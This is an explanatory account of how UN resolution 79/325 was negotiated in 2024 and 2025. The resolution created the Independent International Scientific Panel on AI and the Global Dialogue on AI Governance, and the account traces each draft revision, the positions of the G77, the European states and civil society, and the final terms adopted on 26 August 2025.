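# Spain, Costa Rica and UN resolution 79/325: the negotiation that created the AI Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

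## The mandate and the opening positions, September 2024 to March 2025

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) consists of 40 experts who serve in their personal capacity for three years and issue a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss how to govern AI. The text of the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits both bodies to civilian uses of AI.

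In September 2024, states promised to create the Panel and the Dialogue, but in a few lines that did not settle who would pick the scientists, whether governments would oversee them, or whether the Dialogue could produce agreements. Diplomats settled these points between January and August 2025, in talks led by the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica. Their decisions determine how far anyone can trust the Panel's reports and how much say countries without an AI industry have in discussions of AI governance.

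### What the Assembly can decide, and who drafts for it

Under the UN Charter, a General Assembly resolution, unlike a treaty, can only recommend a course of action to states, except on a few matters such as their dues to the UN budget, where it can bind them. Within the UN itself, however, the Assembly can set up a body, fix its size and rules, and give tasks to the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff.

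Resolution 79/325 uses stronger verbs for setting up the two bodies than for asking states to support them. The UN General Assembly "establishes" the Panel and the Dialogue, "requests" the Secretary-General to recommend 40 members, and "requires" candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest. It only "encourages" states, companies and foundations to support the two bodies with voluntary contributions. No government has to contribute money, attend the Dialogue or change its laws in response to the Panel's findings.

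Since 193 delegations cannot draft a text together from scratch, the President of the General Assembly often appoints two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, to run a negotiation. They call the meetings, collect written proposals and write the drafts, but they cannot impose a text. They usually aim for consensus, meaning adoption without a vote. No state has blocked a text adopted this way, though some may dislike parts of it. The co-facilitators' influence comes from judging which ideas have enough support to go into a draft, which mattered a good deal in early 2025.

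### From an advisory report to a promise

The proposal to pair a scientific panel with a political forum came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group formed in October 2023 with 39 experts from 33 countries. Its final report, released on 19 September 2024, made seven recommendations, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

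*Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN's AI Advisory Body, mainly criticized the exclusion of many countries from international AI governance. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in the global South, took part in none. Its first recommendation was a scientific panel that would publish an annual report, quarterly digests on how AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030), and extra reports when new risks emerged. The second was a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could also share information about serious AI incidents.

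The experts compared how scientific findings would pass between the two bodies to how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, informs diplomats at the UN climate conference. For the panel's internal design, they listed the IPCC among several precedents in their full UN report and warned against copying any of them directly. They suggested 30 to 50 members, some nominated by governments and others self-nominated, much as the advisory body had recruited its own.

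Three days later, on 22 September 2024, the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, with an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to it. Three days is no time at all in UN diplomacy, so the negotiators presumably had the outline well before; the advisory body's interim report had been public since December 2023. In this annex, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states fixed the following:

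- The Panel would sit within the UN, be independent and multidisciplinary, and have "balanced geographic representation". It would assess impacts, risks and opportunities, drawing on existing research networks.
- The Dialogue would involve governments "and all relevant stakeholders" and take place in the margins of existing UN meetings.
- Two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, would work out the rest through talks among governments and consultations with others, for the Assembly to adopt.

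The twice-yearly schedule, the quarterly digests and the sharing of incidents had all been dropped. A letter of 31 January 2025 from the co-facilitators to outside organisations shows that practically everything about the Panel and the Dialogue except their names was still open (United Nations, 2025). The co-facilitators asked what the Panel's mandate and size should be, who should govern it, how its members should be chosen and how often it should report. They also asked what outcomes the Dialogue should achieve, in what format, and with what role for non-governmental participants.

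The agreed wording was also ambiguous. A delegation could read "balanced geographic representation" as requiring scientists from every region or seats for every region's governments. "Involving" stakeholders could mean including them in the same meetings as governments or holding separate ones for them. Both readings came up within weeks.

### The two ambassadors

Philémon Yang, the President of the General Assembly, appointed Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica as co-facilitators in November 2024. The pairing met the Compact's requirement of one developed and one developing country. Beyond that, neither government's published account explains why Yang chose these two. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (2025) describes the job only as developing international governance of AI within the UN framework.

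Chan's record is easier to trace, and most of it is in arms control. The United Nations profile *Ambassador Maritza Chan* lists her as Costa Rica's lead negotiator on the Arms Trade Treaty from 2010 to 2015. In June 2024 she presided over a UN review conference on illicit small arms that ended in a consensus document, and she then chaired the Assembly's disarmament committee in the same session that would take up the AI text. The profile also describes her as a leading advocate of governance frameworks for AI. Costa Rica's science ministry, MICITT, had just produced a national plan for the ethical and responsible use of AI, the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024). For a co-facilitator, though, experience in getting suspicious governments to accept one document is probably more useful than expertise in the subject.

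### Governments or scientists

The first consultation, on 17 January 2025, stayed general. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro*, Japan's deputy ambassador called the two bodies among the Compact's most important commitments (Mikanagi, 2025). Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. Most of its speech was about poor connectivity, missing skills and the danger that AI would widen the digital divide. The Group of 77 (2025) had no proposal yet for the Panel's structure, but it wanted the Dialogue to have "a strong intergovernmental foundation" so that states' priorities would be central to the results.

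A month later, on 19 February, the Group of 77 (2025) set out a full design based on the IPCC. Governments run the IPCC. They meet in plenary, elect a bureau of scientists to lead the work, agree what each report will cover, and approve its summary for policymakers line by line, while researchers write the reports. The G77 wanted the same tiers for AI: a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states with a fair spread of regions, an executive or steering committee, and working groups of independent experts. The Panel would issue annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports, and could commission studies where knowledge was missing, particularly about developing countries.

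The Group described its aim as a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and the argument has some force. Scientific merit, as a selection committee would measure it, tends to be concentrated where there is funding and computing power. The UN's AI Advisory Body had found that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. In a plenary, a state with no well-known AI laboratory has the same seat as one with dozens. Governments also find it harder to dismiss an assessment they have helped to steer.

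One drawback of the G77's proposal is that a government could put pressure on the panel over a finding it dislikes. The G77 did not specify in either of its detailed statements whether its plenary would approve the text of reports, which is the most important power in the IPCC. Speed is perhaps the proposal's weakest point. An IPCC assessment cycle takes five years or more. AI changes faster than the climate, and the G77 wanted a new digest every three months from a panel with several tiers of election and oversight.

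The Nordic countries wanted a governance structure that ensured the Panel's independence, and asked that the Panel make no policy recommendations, according to the Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN's *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2025). In the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Baltic States during 2nd consultation of the intergovernmental process* (2025), Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania wanted both the Panel and the Global Dialogue to be multi-stakeholder, meaning open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

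The European Union also spoke on 19 February, and the Baltic states aligned themselves with its statement, but the text does not seem to be public. The clearest record of the EU's priorities comes from the day the resolution was adopted in August. Speaking for the EU, Denmark told the Assembly that the bloc had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence and a multi-stakeholder Dialogue first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Denmark gave this account in hindsight, but it is consistent with the Nordic and Baltic speeches.

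### What the Dialogue was for

States were divided in the same way over the Dialogue. The Group of 77 wanted two tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and another for academics, companies and civil society to deal with technical and ethical questions. It wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks and mechanisms for cooperation. The Nordic countries wanted no negotiated outcomes. The Baltic states proposed fitting the Dialogue into existing forums, such as the Internet Governance Forum or the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency.

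Outside organisations spoke on 18 February in a three-hour online session, with a limit of three minutes per speaker. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, asked for a multi-stakeholder model across both bodies (*Informal consultations with stakeholders*, 2025). CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, also spoke, and others, including the civil-society group ECNL (2025), sent written answers. The co-facilitators invited governments to attend, but the outside organisations had no part in the drafting.

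The positions of some large powers in these months are harder to establish. On 11 February, a week before the online session, dozens of governments signed a statement at the AI Action Summit in Paris that reaffirmed their commitment to both the Panel and the Dialogue, as the text from the Council of the EU shows. China signed, but the United Kingdom did not, citing national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The United States did not sign either, although the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that US officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance of AI. Neither refusal amounts to a position on the UN bodies, which were a small part of a broad statement. There appears to be no public British statement to the UN talks from January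 to March, and no separate Chinese one. China expressed its views through the joint statements with the G77.

### The elements paper and the reply to it

On 28 February the co-facilitators circulated a three-page outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said the outline contained only points on which they had seen "broad convergence" and was not a proposal for negotiated language.

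On the central dispute, the design of the Panel, the co-facilitators' paper leaned heavily against the G77's position. The Panel would consist of independent experts, chosen for scientific merit with attention to geography, gender, culture and language. A selection committee would oversee open nominations. The paper left out the plenary of governments and the elected bureau that the G77, a bloc of 134 states, had requested nine days earlier. The co-facilitators may have reasoned that states had not converged on an idea if it had strong opponents, however many backed it. But that would not explain why they included the selection committee, which did not fit the G77's design either. The paper was closer to the middle on the Dialogue, which would have "connected" intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder tracks and non-binding outputs.

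When member states met again on 14 March, the Group of 77 (2025) called the paper a good foundation and then took issue with much of it:

- It strongly rejected the selection committee. States would elect the bureau and scientists would qualify on set criteria, so the committee had nothing left to do.
- It rejected "connected" tracks for the Dialogue. Governments should lead on policy and others should supply technical and ethical insight, with any links between the two still to be discussed.
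- It strongly rejected combining the Dialogue with existing meetings, which in its view would reduce a unique platform to a coordination mechanism. It also opposed moving the Dialogue to a new place each year, because that would make it harder for developing countries to take part.
- It saw no need for a high-level review of either body. The co-facilitators had suggested that states might revisit both structures when the Assembly reviews the Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027.

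The Group gave no reason for its last objection, but a plausible one is that opponents could use a scheduled review to weaken or close a body that developing countries had only just obtained. The Group also asked for fellowships and training modelled on the IPCC's scholarships, and for full transparency about funding.

The G77 had about two thirds of the Assembly's 193 votes, so it could in principle have passed its own version if its members had voted together. But a Panel created over European objections would have lacked the goodwill of many countries whose researchers it needed, and winning a vote would not have secured voluntary funding. The two sides also agreed on more than the speeches suggest. Both wanted assessments at least once a year, experts from all regions, and a Panel whose findings would feed into the Dialogue. The co-facilitators had five days to turn these positions into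 a zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, which they issued on 19 March.

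## How the draft changed, March to July 2025

Between 19 March and 17 July 2025, Chan and Gómez issued a zero draft and four revisions, Rev 1 to Rev 4. Delegations met five times on the zero draft, three times on Rev 1 and once on Rev 2, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*, Rahimi-Midani (2025) counts only two sessions for companies, researchers and civil society in the eight-month process, each a couple of hours long. The second took place on 2 April, when only the zero draft existed, so these groups had no meeting at which to comment on the revisions.

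The table shows the main points of dispute. The Rev 1 entries are based on CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary from a civil-society project on digital policy. A dash marks a point the summary does not cover.

| | Zero draft, 19 March | Rev 1, 15 May | Rev 2, 4 June | Rev 3, 24 June | Rev 4, 17 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the Panel | Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; Assembly elects 40 advisers | Appointment committee of 20; states elect half of it | Assembly appoints 40 from the Secretary-General's "closed list" | Same, without the word "closed" | Same as Rev 3, without the clause on state nominations |
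| How states follow its work | No set procedure | Plenary on AI, twice a year | Assembly dialogue, once a year | Assembly dialogue, up to twice a year | Same as Rev 3 |
| Disclosure of interests | Mandatory, at nomination | – | Encouraged, at nomination and afterwards | Mandatory, at nomination and afterwards | Same as Rev 3 |
| Limits on membership | Equal regional shares of the 40 advisers | – | None | Two per nationality; no UN staff | Two per affiliation; no UN staff |
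| Result of the Dialogue | Co-chairs' summary | Summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt | Summary, and a chapter in the high-level review | Summary, and a separate resolution | Summary, and a negotiated declaration |
| Military AI | No mention | – | Compact described as non-military | Outside the resolution | Outside the work of both bodies |

### Who chooses the scientists

The zero draft divided the Panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, after inviting nominations from states, other stakeholders and networks of AI experts. The Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with equal numbers of seats for each of the UN's five regional groups. All 60 members would serve in their personal capacity.

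This looks like an attempt to give the Europeans a committee of scientists and the G77 an elected one. But the Advisory Committee was a poor substitute for the plenary of governments the G77 had asked for. Its members would not represent governments, and they would have very little to do. The Advisory Committee would "contribute", while the Expert Committee would define the research areas, set up the working groups, pick their chairs and oversee every output. The equal shares also favoured the smaller regional groups. The Western and Eastern European groups together have little more than a quarter of the UN's members but would have held 16 of the 40 seats.

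Groups outside government questioned the purpose of the second committee. At the session on 2 April, ARTICLE 19 asked what mandate each committee had and how the two would interact. It also advised against decisions by consensus, which it thought would reduce the findings to the lowest common denominator. Two days later, seven organisations, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, and three individual experts sent the co-facilitators a joint letter, Derechos Digitales' *Written follow-up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025). They called the Panel's composition "government-centric" and warned that the Advisory Committee might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. The warning seems somewhat exaggerated given how few powers the committee had, although a vague right to contribute could have expanded in practice. The signatories also pointed out that good scientists had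 little reason to work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent. Rev 2, Rev 3 and Rev 4 do not provide for pay.

Business groups were happier. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) welcomed the Expert Committee as small enough to keep up with the technology. It mainly asked for a clear statement that the Panel would summarise existing research and not conduct its own. CCIA (2025), the technology companies' association, proposed similar wording. They got this in Rev 1, under which the Panel would synthesise and analyse existing research. Both also wanted people from industry on the Panel, and the co-facilitators neither reserved seats for them nor barred them.

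The most detailed alternative came from Oxford on 28 April. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted to replace the Advisory Committee with a council of 40 member states, which the Assembly would elect for three years. It would work as follows:

- The Secretary-General would propose 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government, and the council would approve the slate.
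- Four working groups would cover capabilities and risks, impacts, accessibility, and the Sustainable Development Goals. Each could include up to three people with industry ties.
- The experts would write the annual report, and their text would stand unless two thirds of the council (27 states) voted to change it. Any single state could add a footnote of dissent.
- The council would approve the final report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by two thirds.

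Morse and colleagues took their precedents from civil aviation and nuclear energy, where bodies of about 35 states oversee technical work. They departed from the IPCC's consensus rule because an annual report needs a much faster procedure. Their proposal was a more candid answer to the G77 than the zero draft, since governments would sit on the council and everyone could read what they were allowed to do. But 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding. Unlike a dissenting footnote, an amendment would change the scientists' own wording, and a reader of the final report might not be able to tell which sentences the scientists had written.

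### The Plenary on AI

In Rev 1 the co-facilitators merged the two committees into a single 40-member Panel and created an Independent Appointment Committee to choose its members. The Secretary-General would appoint ten of the committee's 20 members. A second new body, the Plenary on AI, would elect the other ten from states' nominees. The Plenary would be a subsidiary of the General Assembly and meet twice a year to hear from the Panel, discuss its work, offer input and set the date and place of the next Dialogue.

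Rev 1 combined the plenary that the G77 wanted with a selection committee, which the G77 had strongly rejected in March. The plenary was also much weaker than the IPCC's. CADE's list of the plenary's functions does not include approving reports, deciding what they should cover or electing the Panel's chairs.

Both bodies were gone from the draft within three weeks. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) explained in their letter of 4 June that Rev 2 drew on states' edits and, where states disagreed, on "bridging proposals", but they did not name any state. The best account of the disagreement comes from Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the G77 wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating experts. The Global North, he writes,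 "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Oweke was on one side of the argument and does not name the Plenary, but it closely fits his description.

Under Rev 2 the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people, whom the UN General Assembly would then appoint. "Closed" presumably meant that states could accept or refuse the list but not swap names on it. This resembles the Oxford procedure, with the whole Assembly in place of the council, though nothing shows that the co-facilitators copied it. In place of the Plenary, the Panel would update the Assembly once a year and "hear views", so governments could comment on the work but not direct it. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* records that the Panel's annual report was also now to be "non-prescriptive", close to what the Nordic countries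 had asked for.

In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (17 June 2025), the human-rights group Global Partners Digital praised the Appointment Committee in Rev 1 and called Rev 2 "a clear regression", with a more state-centric way of appointing the Panel. This criticism is only partly right. Rev 2 gave the Assembly the last word on appointments and required the Secretary-General to consider states' nominations, but it gave states no part in screening candidates. Under Rev 1, they would have elected half of the committee that picked the scientists. CADE's summary of Rev 1 shows no committee seats for civil society, so outside groups mainly lost a layer between the Secretary-General and the final list.

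Global Partners Digital also reported that the G77 would not support Rev 2, so both camps were unhappy with the draft. A week later, in Rev 3, the co-facilitators raised the number of updates to the Assembly to as many as two a year, the same frequency as under the Plenary. They also deleted the word "closed" and restored the Panel's power to form working groups, which Rev 2 had left out, but they kept the basic procedure. In Rev 4 they removed the duty to consider nominations from states and others, and added a reference to candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development". This gave the G77 only part of what it wanted, because it wanted developing countries on the Panel but also wanted governments to have a say in who represented them. In August the duty returned, but only for nominations from states.

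### Who may sit on the Panel

The zero draft required all candidates to provide "full disclosure" of financial, professional and personal interests with their nomination. The signatories of the April letter wanted that duty to continue after appointment. In Rev 2 the co-facilitators added disclosure "on an ongoing basis" and widened it to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, but under the new wording the Assembly only "encourages" candidates to comply. The weaker verb is hard to explain, since Oweke recalls wide agreement on protecting the Panel from large technology companies.

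Under Rev 3, the UN General Assembly "requires" disclosure both at nomination and afterwards. Rev 3 also drops the phrase about potential and perceived conflicts. This is probably the clearest case of civil society getting what it asked for. But neither Rev 3 nor Rev 4 specifies who would examine the declarations, whether the public could read them or which interests would disqualify a candidate. Morse and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule that would exclude anyone on the payroll of a company or a government.

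Rev 3 also introduced rules that barred UN employees from serving and allowed no more than two members of the same nationality. In Rev 4 the co-facilitators replaced "nationality" with "affiliation". The nationality limit would have held the United States and China to two of the 40 seats each, whereas the affiliation limit would have stopped a single university or company from filling the Panel but allowed ten Americans from ten different employers. No public source identifies who asked for the change. The adopted text limits members by both nationality and affiliation. Rahimi-Midani objects that this combination may shut out excellent candidates, such as people with two nationalities or several institutional ties, while powerful states can still influence appointments quietly.

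### What the Dialogue would produce

The zero draft called the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". ICC feared that this would lead to separate meetings for governments and everyone else, and proposed returning to the Compact's phrase about governments and all relevant stakeholders. The signatories of the April letter also objected to the wording. The G77 wanted two tracks, but the co-facilitators adopted the Compact's phrase in Rev 1 and kept it in every later draft.

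Rev 1 described the thematic discussions as multi-stakeholder. Rev 2 applied that term to the plenary meeting instead, which would include a high-level segment for governments. Global Partners Digital interpreted this as confining outside groups to a single plenary segment. The new wording does not exclude them from the rest of the Dialogue, but it no longer guarantees them a place there, and the co-facilitators kept it in Rev 3 and Rev 4.

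The signatories had more success with the venue. The zero draft scheduled the first Dialogue for New York in September 2025. The signatories asked for a venue, such as Geneva, that would be safer and more accessible for activists from developing countries. CADE's summaries conflict on whether Rev 1 had already moved the Dialogue to 2026. By Rev 2, it was scheduled for 2026 alongside the AI for Good summit in Geneva, with only a side event in New York in 2025.

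The co-facilitators changed the planned outcome of these meetings with each draft. In the zero draft, the only outcome was a summary by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, which would be non-binding and wouldn't need any state's approval. Under Rev 1, whenever the Dialogue met in New York, the co-chairs would also hold consultations on a declaration for the General Assembly to adopt.

From Rev 2 onward, paragraph 8 covered the matter. In Rev 2 it called for "a substantive chapter on AI governance" in the Assembly's high-level review of the Compact. This would make AI one subject in a general negotiation on digital policy, where states could trade wording on AI for wording on something else. Rev 3 strengthened the paragraph by having two new co-facilitators prepare a separate resolution on AI governance for adoption before the review. Under Rev 4, the co-facilitators of the review would lead negotiations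 on a declaration of "common understandings on priority areas". CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* calls this the main substantive change in that draft. The declaration would feed into the review, but the paragraph did not mention adoption by the Assembly.

In August the Group of 77 said it had pressed throughout for "a clear outcome for the dialogue", so the resolution in Rev 3 was a step towards its position. Business and civil society groups disagreed. ICC wanted the Dialogue to be a place to exchange experience, without becoming "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". The April letter and Global Partners Digital both opposed outcomes that governments alone would negotiate. In Rev 4 the co-facilitators made the declaration "open to the endorsement of all relevant stakeholders", but this did little to meet the objection, because governments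 would still finish writing the text before companies and activists could endorse it.

### Military AI

The zero draft did not limit its scope to civilian AI. Rev 2 used the word "non-military" only in the preamble, to describe the Compact as a set of commitments for the non-military domain. Rev 3 stated that the resolution itself "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". In Rev 4 the co-facilitators extended this limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", so the Panel could no longer argue, as it might have under Rev 3, that it was free to choose military topics.

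No source names a state that demanded the exclusion of the military domain, but there was an institutional reason for it. In December 2024 the Assembly had adopted its first resolution on military AI, on the recommendation of the disarmament committee that Chan chaired, as UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* records. That resolution has a matching clause that excludes the civilian domain, according to the excerpt in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*. Diplomats could therefore present the exclusion as a way to divide the work between two sets of talks.

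Global Partners Digital warned in June that the military exclusion could put many dual-use systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, beyond the reach of the Panel and the Dialogue. The exclusion also went against the request of the April letter's signatories, who had wanted both mandates to rest partly on international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. After the June criticism, the co-facilitators broadened the exclusion twice. The wording in Rev 4 seems to base the exclusion on a system's purpose, so a general-purpose model would stay within the Panel's remit even if armies also used it. The Panel could assess how reliably such a model identifies objects in images, for example, but not how an army uses it to select targets. Predictive policing, another of the signatories' concerns, is presumably still within scope because the police are not the military.

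### Capacity-building, open models and the secretariat

Capacity-building, or helping developing countries acquire the skills and computing power for AI, grew more than any other topic in Rev 3. In Rev 2, "capacity gaps" was a two-word item on the Dialogue's list of topics. In Rev 3, the item ran to about forty words and covered access to AI applications and high-performance computing. The co-facilitators also added a paragraph on how UN agencies should work with the Panel and the Dialogue on capacity-building. The G77 had named capacity-building as its first priority, and these changes came a week after the report that it would not accept Rev 2. Another addition, that voluntary contributions be "made public", matched the G77's request in March for full transparency about funding.

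The paragraph on UN agencies seems weaker in Rev 4 than in Rev 3. In Rev 3 the Assembly "decides" that the two bodies "shall" contribute to capacity-building, while in Rev 4 it "stresses" that they "will" and "encourages" UN agencies to take their work into consideration. CADE considers the Rev 4 paragraph stronger because "will" replaced "shall". In both drafts the agencies would act within their existing mandates and resources, so neither version came with new money.

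Rev 3 also added open-source software, open data and open AI models to the Dialogue's topics. Open models matter to countries that cannot afford to train their own, because anyone can download and adapt them. The item stayed unchanged in Rev 4 and the adopted text. There is no public record of who proposed it or whether anyone opposed it.

The arrangements for staff support, by contrast, became vaguer. In the zero draft, the secretariat would draw on three bodies: the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The signatories of the April letter protested that the UN human rights office was not included. The co-facilitators removed all three names in Rev 2, and in Rev 3 they added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, a group of UN entities with mandates on AI. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby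 governments to protect their mandates, and that states did not want to entrust the secretariat to the digital office. These later drafts did not mention the human rights office, although human rights became a separate topic of the Dialogue.

The G77 had also failed to remove the review of both bodies, but the wording changed. Under Rev 2, the Panel and the Dialogue "shall be reviewed" as part of the review of the Compact. From Rev 3 onward, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of their terms of reference. A review was no longer certain, but if one took place, states could negotiate whether both bodies would continue in their existing form.

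On 17 July Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called Rev 4 the final draft and placed it under a silence procedure, meaning the text would count as agreed unless a state objected by 1 p.m. the next day.

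## The final compromise and its adoption, July and August 2025

The deadline for objections to Rev 4 passed on Friday 18 July. No public document records whether a state objected, and the United Nations calendar of the talks ends with the release of Rev 4 on 17 July. At least one delegation probably did object, because otherwise Rev 4 would have counted as agreed and the co-facilitators would have had no reason to prepare a Rev 5, which has the date 1 August in its file name. The final text differs from Rev 4 in ways that help different camps, so perhaps both sides objected, or one side objected and the other asked for something in return.

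On 19 August the President of the Assembly, Philémon Yang, published Rev 5 with a covering letter, the UN General Assembly's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025), dated 18 August. The letter's file name includes "final draft resolution", so negotiations over the wording had presumably ended by 1 August. Yang also submitted the draft as a formal document, A/79/L.118, according to the UN General Assembly library record. It therefore had no single government sponsor.

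The page with Yang's letter also links to a file named A/79/L.109. That number belongs to the UN General Assembly's *Sevilla Commitment* (2025), a draft on development finance from 17 July, not to an earlier version of the AI draft. The UN General Assembly's *Letters* lists a letter about the Sevilla draft that Yang sent out on 15 August, so staff most likely attached or labelled the wrong file four days later.

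### What changed after Rev 4

Rev 4 and the adopted text differ in substance only in paragraphs 3 and 8. The other changes are copy-editing.

Paragraph 3, on the choice of the Panel's members, again requires the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to nominations from states, and it allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. With 40 seats, the Panel must include people of at least 20 nationalities. The two additions partly offset each other, because governments have a recognised way to put names forward, but a government that nominates ten of its citizens can place two at most. "Due consideration" is also a light duty, since the Secretary-General can consider a nominee and choose someone else.

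The change to paragraph 8 is larger, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls it the most significant since Rev 4. Rev 3 had planned a separate resolution, which CADE says was contentious, and Rev 4 had a negotiated declaration. Under the final text, the two co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will instead hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

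Dropping the declaration probably matters more than using the word "consultations". The co-chairs still have to seek agreement among governments, but they do not have to produce any particular kind of document and could record the common understandings in a two-page note. The word "consultations" may matter less than it seems to, because the UN calendar lists most of the 2025 meetings with member states before the zero draft as "informal consultations", and that process ended in a text that governments had negotiated for months.

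The change of leadership also keeps the AI talks somewhat separate from the rest of the review. The co-chairs of the Dialogue will deal only with AI, unlike the co-facilitators of the review, although their result goes into the same review.

Companies and civil society lost the right to endorse a finished declaration. In exchange, the co-chairs must take their contributions into account while governments are still talking. This is probably better for them because their contributions can still change the wording, although the co-chairs decide how much weight to give each one.

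### How the Panel works

The Secretary-General draws up the list of 40 by weighing candidates' expertise in AI and related fields, interdisciplinary perspective, geography, gender and their countries' technological level. Candidates disclose their interests and commit to work that the UN General Assembly defines as including meeting, drafting and reviewing.

The resolution has no procedure to follow if the Assembly rejects the list. Presumably the Secretary-General would have to submit another. The resolution also has no rules on filling a vacancy or serving a second term.

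Once appointed, the members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. They also decide whether to settle disagreements by vote or by consensus.

The Panel's main product is one summary report a year, "including thematic briefs" where it sees a need. That phrase seems to make the briefs part of the annual report, which would leave the Panel no clear way to respond to important developments between reports. The UN's AI Advisory Body had wanted quarterly digests and extra reports on new risks to fill that gap. On a broader reading, the Panel could publish briefs at any time and collect them in the report later.

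Limiting the Panel to existing research keeps the work manageable for 40 people who have other jobs, but the report will have the same gaps as that research. If few researchers have studied how AI affects farm labour in the Sahel, for example, the Panel can point this out but has no mandate to study the question itself.

Governments do not approve the report before the Panel presents it at the Dialogue, which is the clearest departure from the IPCC model. States keep some influence through appointments, since the Assembly will presumably have to appoint members again after three years. A government that disliked a finding could not change it, but it could oppose reappointing the scientists responsible.

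### How the Dialogue works

The President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write the summary afterwards.

The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries
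- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- whether different countries' approaches to AI governance are compatible
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

All of this has to fit into two days at most, together with speeches by ministers and the presentation of the Panel's report. The co-chairs therefore have real power when they choose the topics. The resolution would allow them to give an afternoon to computing capacity and twenty minutes to human rights, or the reverse.

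The resolution keeps the plan for a launch in New York in 2025 and a first Dialogue in Geneva in 2026. It places the second in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. After that, it specifies only that the Dialogue will alternate between the two cities.

### Money and the 2027 review

The Secretary-General must staff both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so the Assembly gave them tasks without adding to the budget. Any further support depends on voluntary contributions. The resolution mentions travel support for participants from developing countries, but no salaries for the Panel's members.

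Candidates for the Panel must disclose any shares they hold in an AI company. The company may also give the Panel any amount of funding, as long as the contribution is public. Making contributions public is a reasonable safeguard if there are many donors, but it would be less reassuring if one or two AI companies paid for most of the Panel's work, because readers would know about the dependence but could do nothing about it.

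The resolution also keeps the clause that lets states reconsider both bodies in the high-level review. It sets no expiry date for either body, so both would presumably continue if states made no decision. But states could be renegotiating the Panel's mandate while its first members were still serving, because any three-year term that began after the resolution's adoption would run until at least August 2028.

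### The adoption on 26 August

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution without a vote in a week when even a routine text was contested. The day before, it had adopted the Sevilla Commitment by a vote of 158 to 2, with one abstention. On the morning of the AI resolution, the United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the UN press summary. Its representative called the text duplicative and a distraction from the UN's core mission of peace and security.

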